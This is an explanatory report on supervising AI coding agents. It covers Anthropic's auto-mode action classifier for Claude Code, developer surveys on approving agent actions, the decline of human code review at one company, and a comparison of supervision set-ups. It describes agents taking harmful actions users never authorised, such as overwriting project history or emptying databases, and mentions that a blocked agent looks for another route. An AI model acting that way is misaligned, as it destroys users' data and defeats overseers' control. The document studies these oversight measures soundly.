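The first row is the closest to ordinary work, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

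The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Because bad actions are rare too, mistakes can still make up a large share of its blocks. In the invented example, a classifier with these error rates would stop about 4 of the 5 bad actions and also block about 4 of the 995 good ones, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

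Auto mode did far better than people on the testers' commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. However, these commands were clearly dangerous. People have the advantage when the decision depends on what they meant by their own request, and auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on decisions of that kind.

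Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ just because the systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

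None of the 720 prompt injection attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But this is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all attacks without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time.

Auto mode does not replace a barrier. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully. The classifier is most useful to people who would otherwise approve everything or switch the checks off. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments.

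### How experienced developers supervise

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. Before auto mode existed, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

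That explanation is plausible, but the users with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, and they may give it harder tasks. The interruptions are also weak evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user can interrupt in time to redirect a poor design but may be too late to stop a deletion.

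*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among those who said they carefully read all or nearly all of an agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is not statistically significant. Approving some actions quickly can be sensible, but 21% of developers often did so for requests to read secrets or other sensitive files.

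Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The result barely changed after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more. Developers reported their own behavior, and the sample is not representative. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, having discarded most of the others because people answered too quickly or failed other checks.

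In the same survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The same share, 65%, said an agent should check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others might struggle to reconstruct an unauthorised action afterwards.

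Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The researchers divide this work into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating assets (turning repeated guidance into something reusable). To reduce the load, developers put more effort into planning, gave some checking to other agents, and wrote down corrections they kept repeating. So human-written process can result from supervision as well as precede it.

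Before the developers drew diagrams of their own workflows, the researchers showed them an older model of how people supervise machines, which may have influenced the stages they named. The study describes how people supervise but doesn't measure whether one way catches more errors than another. It does suggest why supervision can still be tiring when the agent writes the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The "oversight tax" discussed earlier counts idle turns, so it misses most of this effort.

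### Code review at twice the volume

Code review is often a person's last chance to stop a bad change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number before the order.

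The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Human review fell behind, and automated review took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

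The percentages understate how much the amount of code with no human review grew. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting months, every 100 pull requests before the order became 310 after it, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, about 65 instead of 39, but that increase was much smaller than the growth in volume.

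Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. A manager who looked only at these figures might conclude that the missing reviews had been unnecessary.

They may have been, but a flat revert rate can't prove it. A revert happens only if a change has a defect, someone notices, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious defect, the team notices half of these, and it reverts half of those it notices. The revert rate is 1%. If the share with defects doubled to 8% but the team noticed only a quarter of them and still reverted half of those, the rate would stay at 1%. People who no longer read the code could well notice fewer of its problems.

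Some failures rarely lead to a revert. If an agent let logins last a day instead of thirty minutes, nobody would complain. Duplicated code and weak security can also go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted. The merge rate also depends on the review process that changed, and a more lenient process will let more changes through whatever their quality.

He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes needed repairs. In the two weeks after such a change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code, and another developer might have made the repair instead. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The results don't show that automated review found what people would have found, or that the company understands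 its code as well as before.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the decline in review may be unusually steep. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found a less dramatic difference. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of it.

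### One task under two set-ups

Suppose an agent has to change an application so that it logs users out after thirty minutes of inactivity. The change requires a database migration that will run when the new version is released. In the tightly supervised set-up, the agent works in the developer's terminal with the developer's credentials. The developer approves the plan and then each command, and a colleague reads the code before it merges. In the highly autonomous set-up, the agent works overnight in a sandbox with a test database. A classifier checks its commands, and the change merges and goes live once it passes the tests and an AI review.

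| | Tightly supervised | Highly autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the thirty minutes start | The developer, by approving the plan | The agent, unless the request specifies it |
| Who allows each command | The developer | The sandbox and the classifier |
| Who accepts the change | A colleague | The tests and the AI reviewer |
| Error: the agent counts from login, not from the last action | Visible in the plan; the developer corrects a sentence | Visible when users lose half-finished forms; the team can revert the code but not recover the forms |
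| Error: a command empties the database | Visible at the prompt; if the developer approves it, production data may be lost | Visible in the log or a failed test; the team rebuilds the test database |
| Error: the migration deletes old login records | Visible in review, before release | Visible after release, perhaps months later; the team needs a backup |

Neither set-up is safer in every row. The supervised developer is more likely to get the right feature, but if they approve the command that empties the database, nothing else prevents the damage. The autonomous agent can't reach the production database, so the same mistake is harmless. But its sandbox doesn't limit what the migration it writes can do, because the release system runs the migration later with full access to production data.

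The outcomes in the supervised column also depend on people reading what they approve. The developer may have answered a hundred prompts by the time the colleague opens the code, and the colleague may have many other changes to review. Approving the migration without reading it would let it through, just as the autonomous set-up does.

A team could combine the better parts of both. The developer first decides when the thirty minutes start. The agent then works in the sandbox without permission prompts, and in the morning a person reads the migration and tries it on a copy of the data before release. This takes two short periods of human attention, and the change waits a few hours for review. If several such changes go well, the team could let the agent release changes without waiting for review, as long as they don't touch stored data or access rules. That would follow Jarmak's advice to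 widen an agent's authority one class of action at a time.
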